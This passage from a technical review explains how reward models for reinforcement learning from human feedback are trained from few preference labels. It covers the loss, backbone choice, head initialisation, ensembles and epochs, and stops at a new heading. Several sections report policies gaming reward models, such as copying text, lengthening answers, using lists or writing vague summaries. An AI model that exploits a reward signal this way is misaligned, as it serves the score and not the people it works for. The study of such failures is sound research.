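# Training reward models from few human preference labels: initialisation, auxiliary losses and data augmentation

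## What a reward model learns from comparisons, and what goes wrong when there are few

A reward model is a neural network that scores a piece of behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer or a few seconds of a simulated robot's movement. The score is meant to track human preference. Developers use reward models for goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People can usually tell which of two answers is better, even when they cannot say precisely what makes an answer good. Developers therefore collect many such judgements, fit the reward model to them, and use its scores in place of human judgement to train or select another system, the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

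The human judgements are the expensive part. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives about $500,000 as the size of a smaller contract with a labelling company. To get more out of each label, researchers have modified the same basic procedure by starting from better weights, training the network on other material first, adding terms to the training loss, or generating extra training pairs.

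### From comparisons to a policy

The modern form of that procedure comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which people compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent moving a simulated robot or playing an Atari game. They marked the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. A network predicted a reward for every time step, and a clip's score was the sum of those rewards. The agent trained on the predicted rewards while people continued to compare clips of its newest behaviour. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels per task performed nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, though the human-labelled results come from a single run per task. The Atari games took 5,500 labels each, and the results were more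 uneven. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips, for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons that took people less than an hour.

For language models, the behaviour is text, and a comparison is one human label that records which of two responses to a prompt is better. The preferred response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". The reward model usually starts as a copy of a pretrained language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small new layer, the reward head, which outputs a single number. The rest of the network is called the backbone. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues built an early version on GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Their labellers picked the best of four responses, which spread the time spent reading the prompt over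 more options.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Nearly all of this work trains the reward model with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write r for the reward model's score. The model's predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen response is

P = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The training loss for the pair is −ln P, and the total loss is the average over all pairs. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

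Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected response 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so P = σ(0.8), or about 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the labeller had picked the other response, the same scores would give a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. Training adjusts the weights to widen the gap between the scores. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has size 1 − P, which is 0.31 here and falls to about 0.05 at a gap of 3. It never reaches zero, so widening the gap always lowers the loss.

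Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Adding 5 to both gives 6.2 and 5.4, but the difference is still 0.8, so the probability remains 0.69 and the loss 0.37. In general, (r_chosen + c) − (r_rejected + c) = r_chosen − r_rejected for any constant c, and c can differ from prompt to prompt. Comparisons therefore cannot show whether a score of 2 on one prompt is better than a score of 1 on another. Developers usually choose the constant by convention. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to mean 0 and variance 1 over the starting policy's responses, and some later training losses include a penalty that fixes the constant.

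The same idea applies to other kinds of label. With four options, the predicted probability that a person picks each one is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. For clips, the sum of the rewards at each step replaces r. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

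A scalar reward model outputs one number directly. A generative reward model first writes a judgement of the response and then derives a score from it. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained both types on the same human data and tested them on RM-Bench, a set of prompts paired with correct and subtly wrong responses. The best scalar model reached 82.4% accuracy and the best generative model 84.2%, or 85.5% after averaging 32 judgements. A single generative judgement took more than 100 times as much computation as a scalar score, which matters when a training run needs many scores. The generative approach failed from the scalar models' starting network and worked only from a different one that already reasoned in text, so the comparison is not quite like for like. Most research on scarce labels concerns scalar models.

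### How many comparisons count as few

Label counts in published projects span several orders of magnitude. The largest count comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models whose developers collected 40 million preference pairs and curated 26 million of them, using human labellers and language-model judges that followed human guidance. Datasets labelled entirely by people are far smaller.

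| Project | Labels | What each label records |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, simulated robotics | 700 per task | better of two clips |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 5,500 per game | better of two clips |
| Ziegler and colleagues, style of text | 5,000 | best of four continuations |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summarisation | 60,000 | best of four summaries |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | better of two responses, and by how much |
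| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | better of two responses, and by how much |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 26 million curated | better of two responses, by people and models |

According to Lambert, the two HelpSteer sets are the largest human preference datasets that developers have released for models in recent years. Each comparison in HelpSteer3 needed three to five annotators, so the full set took at least 120,000 separate judgements. "Few" can therefore reasonably mean anything from a few hundred to a few tens of thousands of human comparisons, which covers most projects outside the largest companies.

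The number of labels needed depends on the task. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive or vividly descriptive style, evaluators had almost no preference between policies trained with 5,000 labels and those trained with 20,000. Summarisation was harder. Labelling only the original model's output often led to inaccurate summaries, and the team had to keep collecting labels as the policy changed.

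### Optimising against the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, which samples n responses from the policy, scores each one, and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The alternative is to train the policy by reinforcement learning, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected while limiting how far any single update can move the policy.

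Both methods pull the policy's output away from where it started. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, take responses from the current policy, compute for each the logarithm of its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting policy, and average. For best-of-n the conventional figure is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward, so that the policy maximises

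r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the current policy, ρ the starting policy and β the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues added it partly to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores still mean something.

Outside that range, over-optimisation sets in: the scores keep rising while the responses get no better, or get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this without collecting human labels at every step. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then tracked the gold score as they optimised a policy against the smaller models. For best-of-n, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and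 α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). It therefore rises to a peak at d = α/(2β) and then falls. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although they warned that this could depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely improved on the loss from random guessing (ln 2). Above that, more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but training once on four times as many comparisons helped substantially. The 2,000 threshold is specific to their setup, which used GPT-3 models and one broad mix of instructions. Christiano and colleagues had needed only 700 labels for simpler robotics tasks.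 Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models did not need much less data to pass the threshold, but they noted that other results inside OpenAI disagreed.

They found no clean formula for the effect of data. Four years later Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached with each. That peak grew slowly, roughly as the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. By this formula, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the peak about four-fifths as much as going from 600 to 6,000. Plain ln M fits the data almost as well as √(ln M) (R² of 0.990 against 0.992 for the smallest model), but the data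 clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or to its square root.

The argument behind the formula assumes that the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the labels give no information about any others. If a fraction p of responses suits a given prompt, the policy effectively chooses the best of at most 2pM candidates. The expected best of N normal draws is at most s√(2 ln N) above the average, so the expected gain is at most s√(2 ln(2pM)). By a separate argument, the gain is also at most s√(2K) under a KL budget of K. The smaller of these two caps limits the gain, so the KL budget should grow only logarithmically with the number of comparisons, and a policy should be optimised less strongly against a reward model trained on few labels.

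These results may not carry over to small human datasets, for two reasons. The experiments used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the 600-comparison run covered only two prompts, whereas a human dataset of that size would normally cover hundreds. The theory also treats rewards as independent, which leaves out most of what a pretrained network contributes, because with such a network a label on one response is informative about similar ones. Better starting weights and auxiliary losses are meant to strengthen that transfer, and the formula does not limit how much they can help.

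Full optimisation runs take a lot of compute, so most papers report accuracy on a fixed benchmark instead. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) has 2,985 prompts on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning (including code), each with a verified better and worse response. It measures how often a reward model scores the better response higher, so guessing scores 50%. The best models now exceed 95%, so the benchmark can barely distinguish them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 mostly new prompts on factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several right answers. In all but the last area, the model must find the one correct response among four, so guessing scores 25%.

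### Three failures of small label sets

Overfitting is the most familiar problem. A large network can memorise individual labelled pairs, including the many whose labels are mistaken or arbitrary. When Ziegler and colleagues labelled four-way comparisons themselves, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry loss makes overfitting worse, because once the network orders every training pair correctly, doubling all the scores lowers the loss further without improving any ranking. The standard defence has been to train for only one epoch, but eight of the eighteen best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained had two.

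A reward model that does not overfit may still be wrong, because many different reward functions fit the same labels. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for rewards inferred from expert demonstrations, and it also applies to comparisons. The free constant in the Bradley–Terry model is harmless, since it never changes which response to a prompt wins, but the ambiguity can be harmful when there are fewer comparisons than weights. The GPT-2 backbone of Ziegler and colleagues describes a text with 1,280 numbers, so a linear reward head has 1,280 weights. If the backbone is frozen and the head is trained on 700 comparisons, each comparison constrains the weights in one direction, which leaves at least 580 directions in which they can change without altering any training prediction. These changes can greatly alter scores on new responses,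 and a different random seed may be enough to cause them. Christiano and colleagues saw this problem in the game Pong. When they collected labels only at the start of training, the reward model captured part of the goal, and some agents learned to avoid losing points but never to score, so rallies went on forever.

The labels may also favour a shortcut, a feature that correlates with preference in the training data but is not what people value. In the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, some labellers seem to have checked accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences, and the policy learned to copy. The most common shortcut is length. Wang and colleagues tested two of their reward models on pairs in which the correct response was short. The model trained on the English-language parts of their data preferred the correct response 84.6% of the time when the wrong one was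 also short, but only 59.8% when the wrong one was long. For the model trained on the multilingual part, the drop was from 84.7% to 78.3%. The English parts held about four times as many comparisons, so having more labels does not prevent the problem when the labels themselves favour the shortcut.

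## Choosing the starting model and attaching the reward head

A few thousand comparisons cannot determine billions of weights, so a trained reward model keeps much of what its backbone had already learned. The result therefore also depends on choices that require no extra labels: which language model to start from, how to initialise the reward head, which weights to update, and how many epochs to train for.

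### Base, supervised or instruction-tuned

Language models usually come in several versions, any of which can serve as the reward model's backbone. A base model has learned only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to reproduce good example answers, and later stages train it on preferences or on tasks with checkable answers. Developers call the finished version instruction-tuned.

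OpenAI reported in 2022 that the choice of starting model made little difference for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its 6-billion-parameter reward model started from a copy of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on nine public datasets of language and reasoning questions. OpenAI used this copy mostly for historical reasons, and plain GPT-3 or the SFT model gave similar results. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but their training was unstable, so OpenAI used the 6-billion-parameter model for policies of every size.

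Later evidence suggests the opposite. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, varying the starting model, the comparisons, the learning rate and the number of epochs. Five of the starting models are Llama 3.1 8B or derived from it: Meta's base model, Meta's instruction-tuned version, and three successive stages of Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The Tulu stages are SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model), then reinforcement learning. Two more starting models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives the best RewardBench 2 score from each starting model after training on the same roughly 350,000 comparisons.

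| Starting model | Average | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 64.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after SFT | 68.2 | 57.9 | 89.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 68.7 | 62.8 | 86.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 61.7 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 68.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 73.3 | 71.6 | 79.8 |

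Moving from the base to the instruction-tuned version added 7.9 points for Llama and 5.1 for Qwen, while moving from the 8-billion-parameter to the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama added only 3.3. Specific skills also carried over from the starting model to the reward model. Qwen is strong at mathematics, and the reward model built on its instruction-tuned version beat both 70-billion-parameter reward models in mathematics. Among reward models built on the Tulu series, safety scores dropped after the SFT stage, as they did in the Tulu models themselves.

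Each figure is the best of several runs, so small differences such as the half point between the Tulu stages mean little. The larger gaps are less likely to be luck. Malik and colleagues did most of their early tuning on the Tulu SFT model, which should have favoured it, yet the instruction-tuned Llama still scored 4.6 points higher. One plausible reason for the disagreement with OpenAI is that the InstructGPT starting points were all lightly modified versions of GPT-3. InstructGPT's SFT stage used only about 13,000 prompts, whereas current post-training changes a model much more.

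GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged 270,000 of the 350,000 comparisons in these experiments, so most of the labels were not human. The other 80,000 comparisons were selected from existing datasets. The backbone should matter more with fewer labels, because training has less opportunity to overwrite it, but these experiments did not test that.

### Matching the reward model to the policy

The backbone that scores best on a benchmark can be a poor choice for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train policies against 17 of their reward models, one policy per reward model. Every policy started from the Tulu 3 8B SFT model, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmark tasks. They also used the 17 reward models for best-of-16 selection from that starting model, on a slightly different set of tasks.

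| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, trained on comparisons that cover the PPO prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained on comparisons with other prompts | 65.6 and 66.7 | 58.5 and 57.0 | 49.2 and 50.0 |
| Three built on instruction-tuned Llama | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
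| Three deliberately bad ones | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points, while one that scored 49.8 but shared the policy's lineage raised it by 6.1. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap. The three Llama-based reward models were still the best of the 17 at best-of-16 selection, so they could rank the Tulu model's answers well, and the poor results appeared only when PPO changed the policy.

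Malik and colleagues did not establish the cause, but another of their experiments suggests a possible one. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and ranked them with each reward model. Reward models ranked answers from their own backbone or its close relatives slightly higher than other reward models did, regardless of which comparisons they had trained on. One conjecture is that such a bias could pull a policy towards another model's habits during PPO without improving its answers.

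The finding rests on one policy and three mismatched reward models, so it may not generalise. The mismatch was also small, since the instruction-tuned Llama and Tulu share a pretrained base and differ only in later training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a strong reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. For a project with few labels, the choice of backbone therefore depends partly on whether the reward model will be used for best-of-n selection, where the strongest available backbone is preferable, or for PPO, where a close relative of the policy is.

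### Values inherited from pretraining

A backbone also brings preferences that no labeller expressed. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for them by asking questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scoring every token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary as the answer. Because this covers every possible one-token answer, the results do not depend on which answers a policy produces.

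They applied the method to ten leading reward models from RewardBench, all built on either Llama or Google's Gemma. Using 54 variants of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, they compared how the models ranked words from two lists compiled by psychologists. One list covers "agency", or individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "ability". The other covers "communion", or relationships, with words such as "love" and "family". For the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the negative questions. The ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

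The same difference appears in the language models before any reward training. Christian and colleagues showed this first with the probabilities that the models give to the listed words, and then by treating the difference between two language models as a reward model. The second method follows from the KL-penalised reward that developers use in reinforcement learning. For a starting policy ρ and penalty strength β, the best policy is

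π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + c(x),

where c(x) depends only on the prompt. Any two language models therefore define an implicit reward, namely the one for which ideal reinforcement learning would turn the first model into the second.

In practice this log ratio is largest for tokens that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities, p and q, which gives ½(p + q)(ln q − ln p). Suppose one token's probability rises from a billionth to a millionth, and another's from 0.1 to 0.4. The plain log ratios are 6.9 and 1.4, which ranks the irrelevant token first, whereas the weighted values are about 0.000003 and 0.35. With Gemma 2 2B as the first model and Llama 3.2 3B as the second, both instruction-tuned,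 "Freedom" ranked first among about 85,500 shared tokens, and "Love" ranked second from last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, and the gap mostly grew with size, so choosing a larger backbone does not remove it.

Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the small Llama and Gemma models with identical settings to find out how many comparisons would remove the gap between them. They used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from one dataset, or 77,000 from another. In the run with 77,000, the gap narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training, and never closed. The choice of dataset mattered little, but more comparisons helped, and it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of the gap. Reward models built on Qwen leaned towards communion even more strongly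 than Gemma's, and they still differed from both families after 100,000 comparisons. Another group's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training included a text-generation loss that preserves the backbone's features.

All the purely human datasets in the earlier table have fewer than 100,000 labels, so reward models trained on them probably keep much of this inheritance. This would make sense if few comparisons bear on whether freedom matters more than love, because the labels would then do little to change the backbone's leaning. The practical importance is less clear, because one-word answers to loaded questions are far from ordinary chatbot use, where the content of a long answer may dominate its score. Earlier work from the same group found similar patterns in answers of two to nine tokens, which suggests that the effect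 may extend to longer answers, but these are still short.

### Random seeds and ensembles

Backbones that differ only in their random seed can produce different reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Only the seed changed between runs of the same size, and it determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model with five further seeds, giving 25 reward models for each size and task. Two tasks used human comparisons, one of summaries of Reddit posts and one of chatbot replies. The reply task had about 22,000 training comparisons, well within the range that counts as few.

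The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points, around averages of 66% to 71%. Eisenstein and colleagues then gave pairs of reward models the same 16 responses and recorded how often both scored the same one highest. Random picks would agree 6% of the time.

| Task and size | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining, different fine-tuning seeds |
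|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 45% | 70% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 39% | 65% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 40% | 57% |
| Replies, 220 million | 41% | 62% |
| Replies, 770 million | 41% | 58% |
| Replies, 3 billion | 44% | 55% |

In best-of-n selection, reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time. Models that shared a backbone but had different fine-tuning seeds still disagreed in 30% to 45% of cases, and larger models did not agree more. Held-out accuracy did not reveal this disagreement because the held-out pairs resemble the training pairs, whereas best-of-n selection depends on the few responses with extreme scores.

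Those extreme scores also tend to be too high. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88. Reward models with the same pretraining gave those picks 2.63 on average, and those with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Part of the apparent gain therefore came from the first model's errors, some of which were shared by the models with the same pretraining.

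Combining the scores of several reward models in an ensemble can cancel errors that the models do not share. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five and tried the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. Bradley–Terry scores contain a free constant for each prompt, so a median or minimum across models is meaningless unless the models use the same constant. To align the constants, they added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls that sum towards zero. The mean usually worked about as well as any of the other methods.

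With the 3-billion-parameter models, the summary that a single reward model picked from 64 beat an ordinary summary from the SFT policy 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and to 90.0% with one that varied the pretraining seed. The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. Both kinds of ensemble also did better than single reward models when the judge was Google's PaLM 2, which did not have that training. By that measure, varying the pretraining seed had a significant advantage on summaries, but not on chatbot replies.

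Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds helped more when a weaker KL penalty let reinforcement learning optimise the reward more strongly. On the reply task, with the smallest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues halved the penalty from 0.05 to 0.025. The judge's average score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 for policies trained on a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds, and only from 1.75 to 1.22 for an ensemble with different pretraining seeds.

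No ensemble corrected errors that all its members shared. Lists made up about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected replies in the human comparisons, but about half of the policy's replies after reinforcement learning against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, since a vague summary contains less to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data, so they agree and the ensemble shows no sign of uncertainty.

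Few projects can pretrain five backbones, although Eisenstein and colleagues released theirs. Projects could instead combine reward models from different model families, whose errors should overlap less. The PPO results of Malik and colleagues suggest caution, however, because most members of such an ensemble would not share the policy's lineage.

### The reward head

Ziegler and colleagues used a linear reward head with random initial weights, so the score is r = v · h, where h is the final hidden state and v is a vector of weights of the same length. When they collected labels during policy training, they retrained the reward model 19 times. Each time they put a new random head on the original language model and trained it for one pass over all the labels collected so far, so no version built on the mistakes of an earlier one.

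The size of the initial weights affects the loss at the start of training. If h has d entries of typical size 1 and the weights are independent with standard deviation s, the initial scores have a standard deviation of s√d. Setting s to 1/√d makes this 1, which for the 1,280 entries of GPT-2 means s ≈ 0.028. With s = 1, scores would spread over tens of units, and any pair in which the rejected response scored much higher than the preferred one would produce a very large loss. Rescaling the scores after training, as Ziegler and colleagues did, would not prevent this.

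Even a head of sensible size can damage the backbone. A training step on a comparison moves the head's weights v towards the difference between the two hidden states. It also pushes the chosen response's hidden state along v and the rejected response's against it. Both changes are proportional to 1 − P, the error in the predicted probability. At the start v is random, so the backbone's features shift in a direction unrelated to preference. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) analyses this effect in a simple linear network and proves that it can harm predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

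Suppose, for example, that people value accuracy (a) and clarity (c) equally, so the true reward is a + c. The backbone computes one feature, f = b₁a + b₂c, and pretraining has already set both b₁ and b₂ to their ideal value of 1. The head multiplies this feature by v, which should also be 1 but starts at 0. In the training data, c is always 0, so responses differ only in accuracy. To keep the algebra short, assume that training fits the true rewards directly by squared error, in very small steps.

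The error per unit of accuracy is e = 1 − vb₁. Each step changes v in proportion to e·b₁ and b₁ in proportion to e·v, while b₂ stays at 1 because clarity never varies in the training examples. These updates keep v² − b₁² constant at its starting value of −1. Training stops when vb₁ = 1, so v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The network now fits every training example perfectly. However, the backbone started with the right features, and fine-tuning increased b₁ but did not change the clarity feature, so a unit of clarity adds only 0.79 to the score. If one new response is 1.1 units clearer and 1 unit less accurate than another, it should score 0.1 higher, but the network scores it about 0.14 lower.

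The remedy is to train the head first with the backbone frozen, then train everything together. In the example, v rises to 1 and the error disappears, so the second stage does not distort the features. Starting the head at or near zero does not solve the problem by itself, because the features still change while the head is learning, as the example also shows. The theory is incomplete. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features* proves that the remedy works when the pretrained features are perfect, but in that case training the head alone would be enough.

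Real features are imperfect and need some adjustment, which is a reason not to train the head for too long. Once the head fits the labels, 1 − P is close to zero and the backbone hardly changes. In an image classification example from *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023), stopping the first stage early worked better than skipping it or running it to convergence. The paper also uses label smoothing, which lowers a target of 1 slightly so that some error remains to change the features.

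There is more reason to stop training the head early when labels are scarce, because the head often has more weights than there are comparisons. If fully trained, it may memorise the data, including mistaken labels, before the backbone changes at all. Held-out comparisons can show when to stop. The evidence for training the head first comes mainly from classification, so its value for reward models is still largely an extrapolation. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) applies the same diagnosis to reward models, that a new head can distort the backbone's features, but addresses it by continuing to train the backbone to generate text.

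### Which weights to train

Developers can update every weight, only the head, or something in between. Freezing the backbone keeps its features unchanged, but the final layer may then be the wrong place to read them, so some methods attach the head to a middle layer. The usual compromise is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and adds a small trainable correction to some of them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the correction is the product of a 4,096 × k matrix and a k × 4,096 matrix. With k = 32, the setting that Christian and colleagues used, the correction has about 260,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

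Another way to protect the backbone is to give it a much lower learning rate than the head. *PIRA* (Xue, 2025) trained the backbone with LoRA at a rate of 0.000001 and a randomly initialised head at 0.0005, which is 500 times higher. The head can then adapt while the backbone has barely moved, much as in head-first training but without a separate stage. The main experiments in *PIRA* do not isolate the effect of the two rates, so the evidence for this setting is that it was part of a recipe that worked.

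The largest gain in that recipe came from adding an instruction to the model's input. Reward models normally receive a prompt and a response with no indication that the task is to judge the response. Xue put an instruction to evaluate the response before each pair, chosen at random from a set that a language model drafted and people reviewed. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 73.0% on one preference dataset and from 67.2% to 69.2% on another. The instruction also improved two competing methods, which suggests that it helps independently of the rest of the recipe. It needs no extra labels, and it probably works by making the final hidden state carry information about quality that the head would otherwise have to learn to extract from comparisons. Averaging the scores from six different instructions made the results more stable, but scoring then took six times as much computation.

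Ziegler and colleagues went further and tried using one network, with two output layers, as both policy and reward model. They hoped that policy training would strengthen the reward model, but could not make the shared network work. Because the policy trained on 2 million episodes and the reward model on at most 60,000 labels, keeping the reward model accurate took many passes over those labels, and it overfitted. They therefore kept two separate networks, both starting from the same language model.

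### How many epochs

OpenAI trained the InstructGPT reward model for one epoch because further passes quickly raised the loss on held-out comparisons. At first, even one pass caused overfitting, because each response appeared in several comparisons. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Nine responses yield 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the network could make eight separate updates on the same response in one epoch.

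OpenAI solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step and averaging their losses. Each ranking then contributes to a single update, and the network processes each of the nine responses once, instead of the 72 evaluations that separate pairs would require. Overfitting stopped, and held-out accuracy improved considerably. The pairs from one ranking also carry less information than their number suggests. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, about half as much as 36 independent yes-or-no answers. InstructGPT's 33,000 training prompts could produce between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, but the number of rankings is a better guide to how much human judgement the data contained.

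The resulting reward models also generalised to new labellers. OpenAI divided its labellers into five groups, trained on four groups at a time, and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the held-out group, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training data.

Malik and colleagues found that a second epoch often helps. The table shows average RewardBench 2 scores from their first experiments on this question. Within each row, only the number of epochs differs.

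| Starting model and comparisons | Learning rate | One epoch | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT, Tulu comparisons | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu SFT, Tulu comparisons | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu SFT, Tulu comparisons | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu SFT, Skywork comparisons | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen, Tulu comparisons | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

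At the two lower learning rates, the second epoch raised the score and the third never raised it further. At the highest rate, every extra epoch lowered it. This may partly explain the older advice, because OpenAI used a learning rate of 0.000009 for InstructGPT and Ziegler and colleagues used about 0.000018, both above the rates at which a second epoch helped. Malik and colleagues used at least 80,000 comparisons in every run. A project with 5,000 labels has less variety to learn from in a second pass, so it should test whether a second epoch helps.

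Some overfitting may do little harm to the final policy. A reward model trained for three epochs at the highest learning rate scored 49.8 on the benchmark, but PPO against it produced a policy that scored 60.2, close to the 60.7 reached with the reward model's one-epoch counterpart.

Eisenstein and colleagues saved the network at intervals and kept the version that did best on held-out comparisons, so they didn't have to fix the number of epochs in advance. Choosing a version this way is harder with few labels. An accuracy of 70% measured on 500 held-out comparisons has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is as large as many of the differences between one epoch and two. Holding out more comparisons would make the estimate more precise but leave fewer for training.

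## Training the reward model before any human labels are used

A pretrained backbone has not been trained to score responses, so the reward model normally has to learn this entirely from a few thousand human comparisons. To reduce this reliance, several groups first train the reward model on cheap, plentiful comparisons, such as pairs of forum answers with different numbers of votes, and then fine-tune it on the human comparisons. Most of these groups use the Bradley–Terry loss in both stages.

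A small set of human labels leaves many directions in the head's weights undetermined, so they stay at their random starting values. Training first on millions of easily obtained comparisons can give those directions useful values, which training on the human labels then only has to correct. The drawback is that the reward model keeps whatever it learned from those comparisons wherever the human labels have no bearing. The value of the extra stage therefore depends on what the comparisons measure and where that differs from human preference.

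### Votes on web forums

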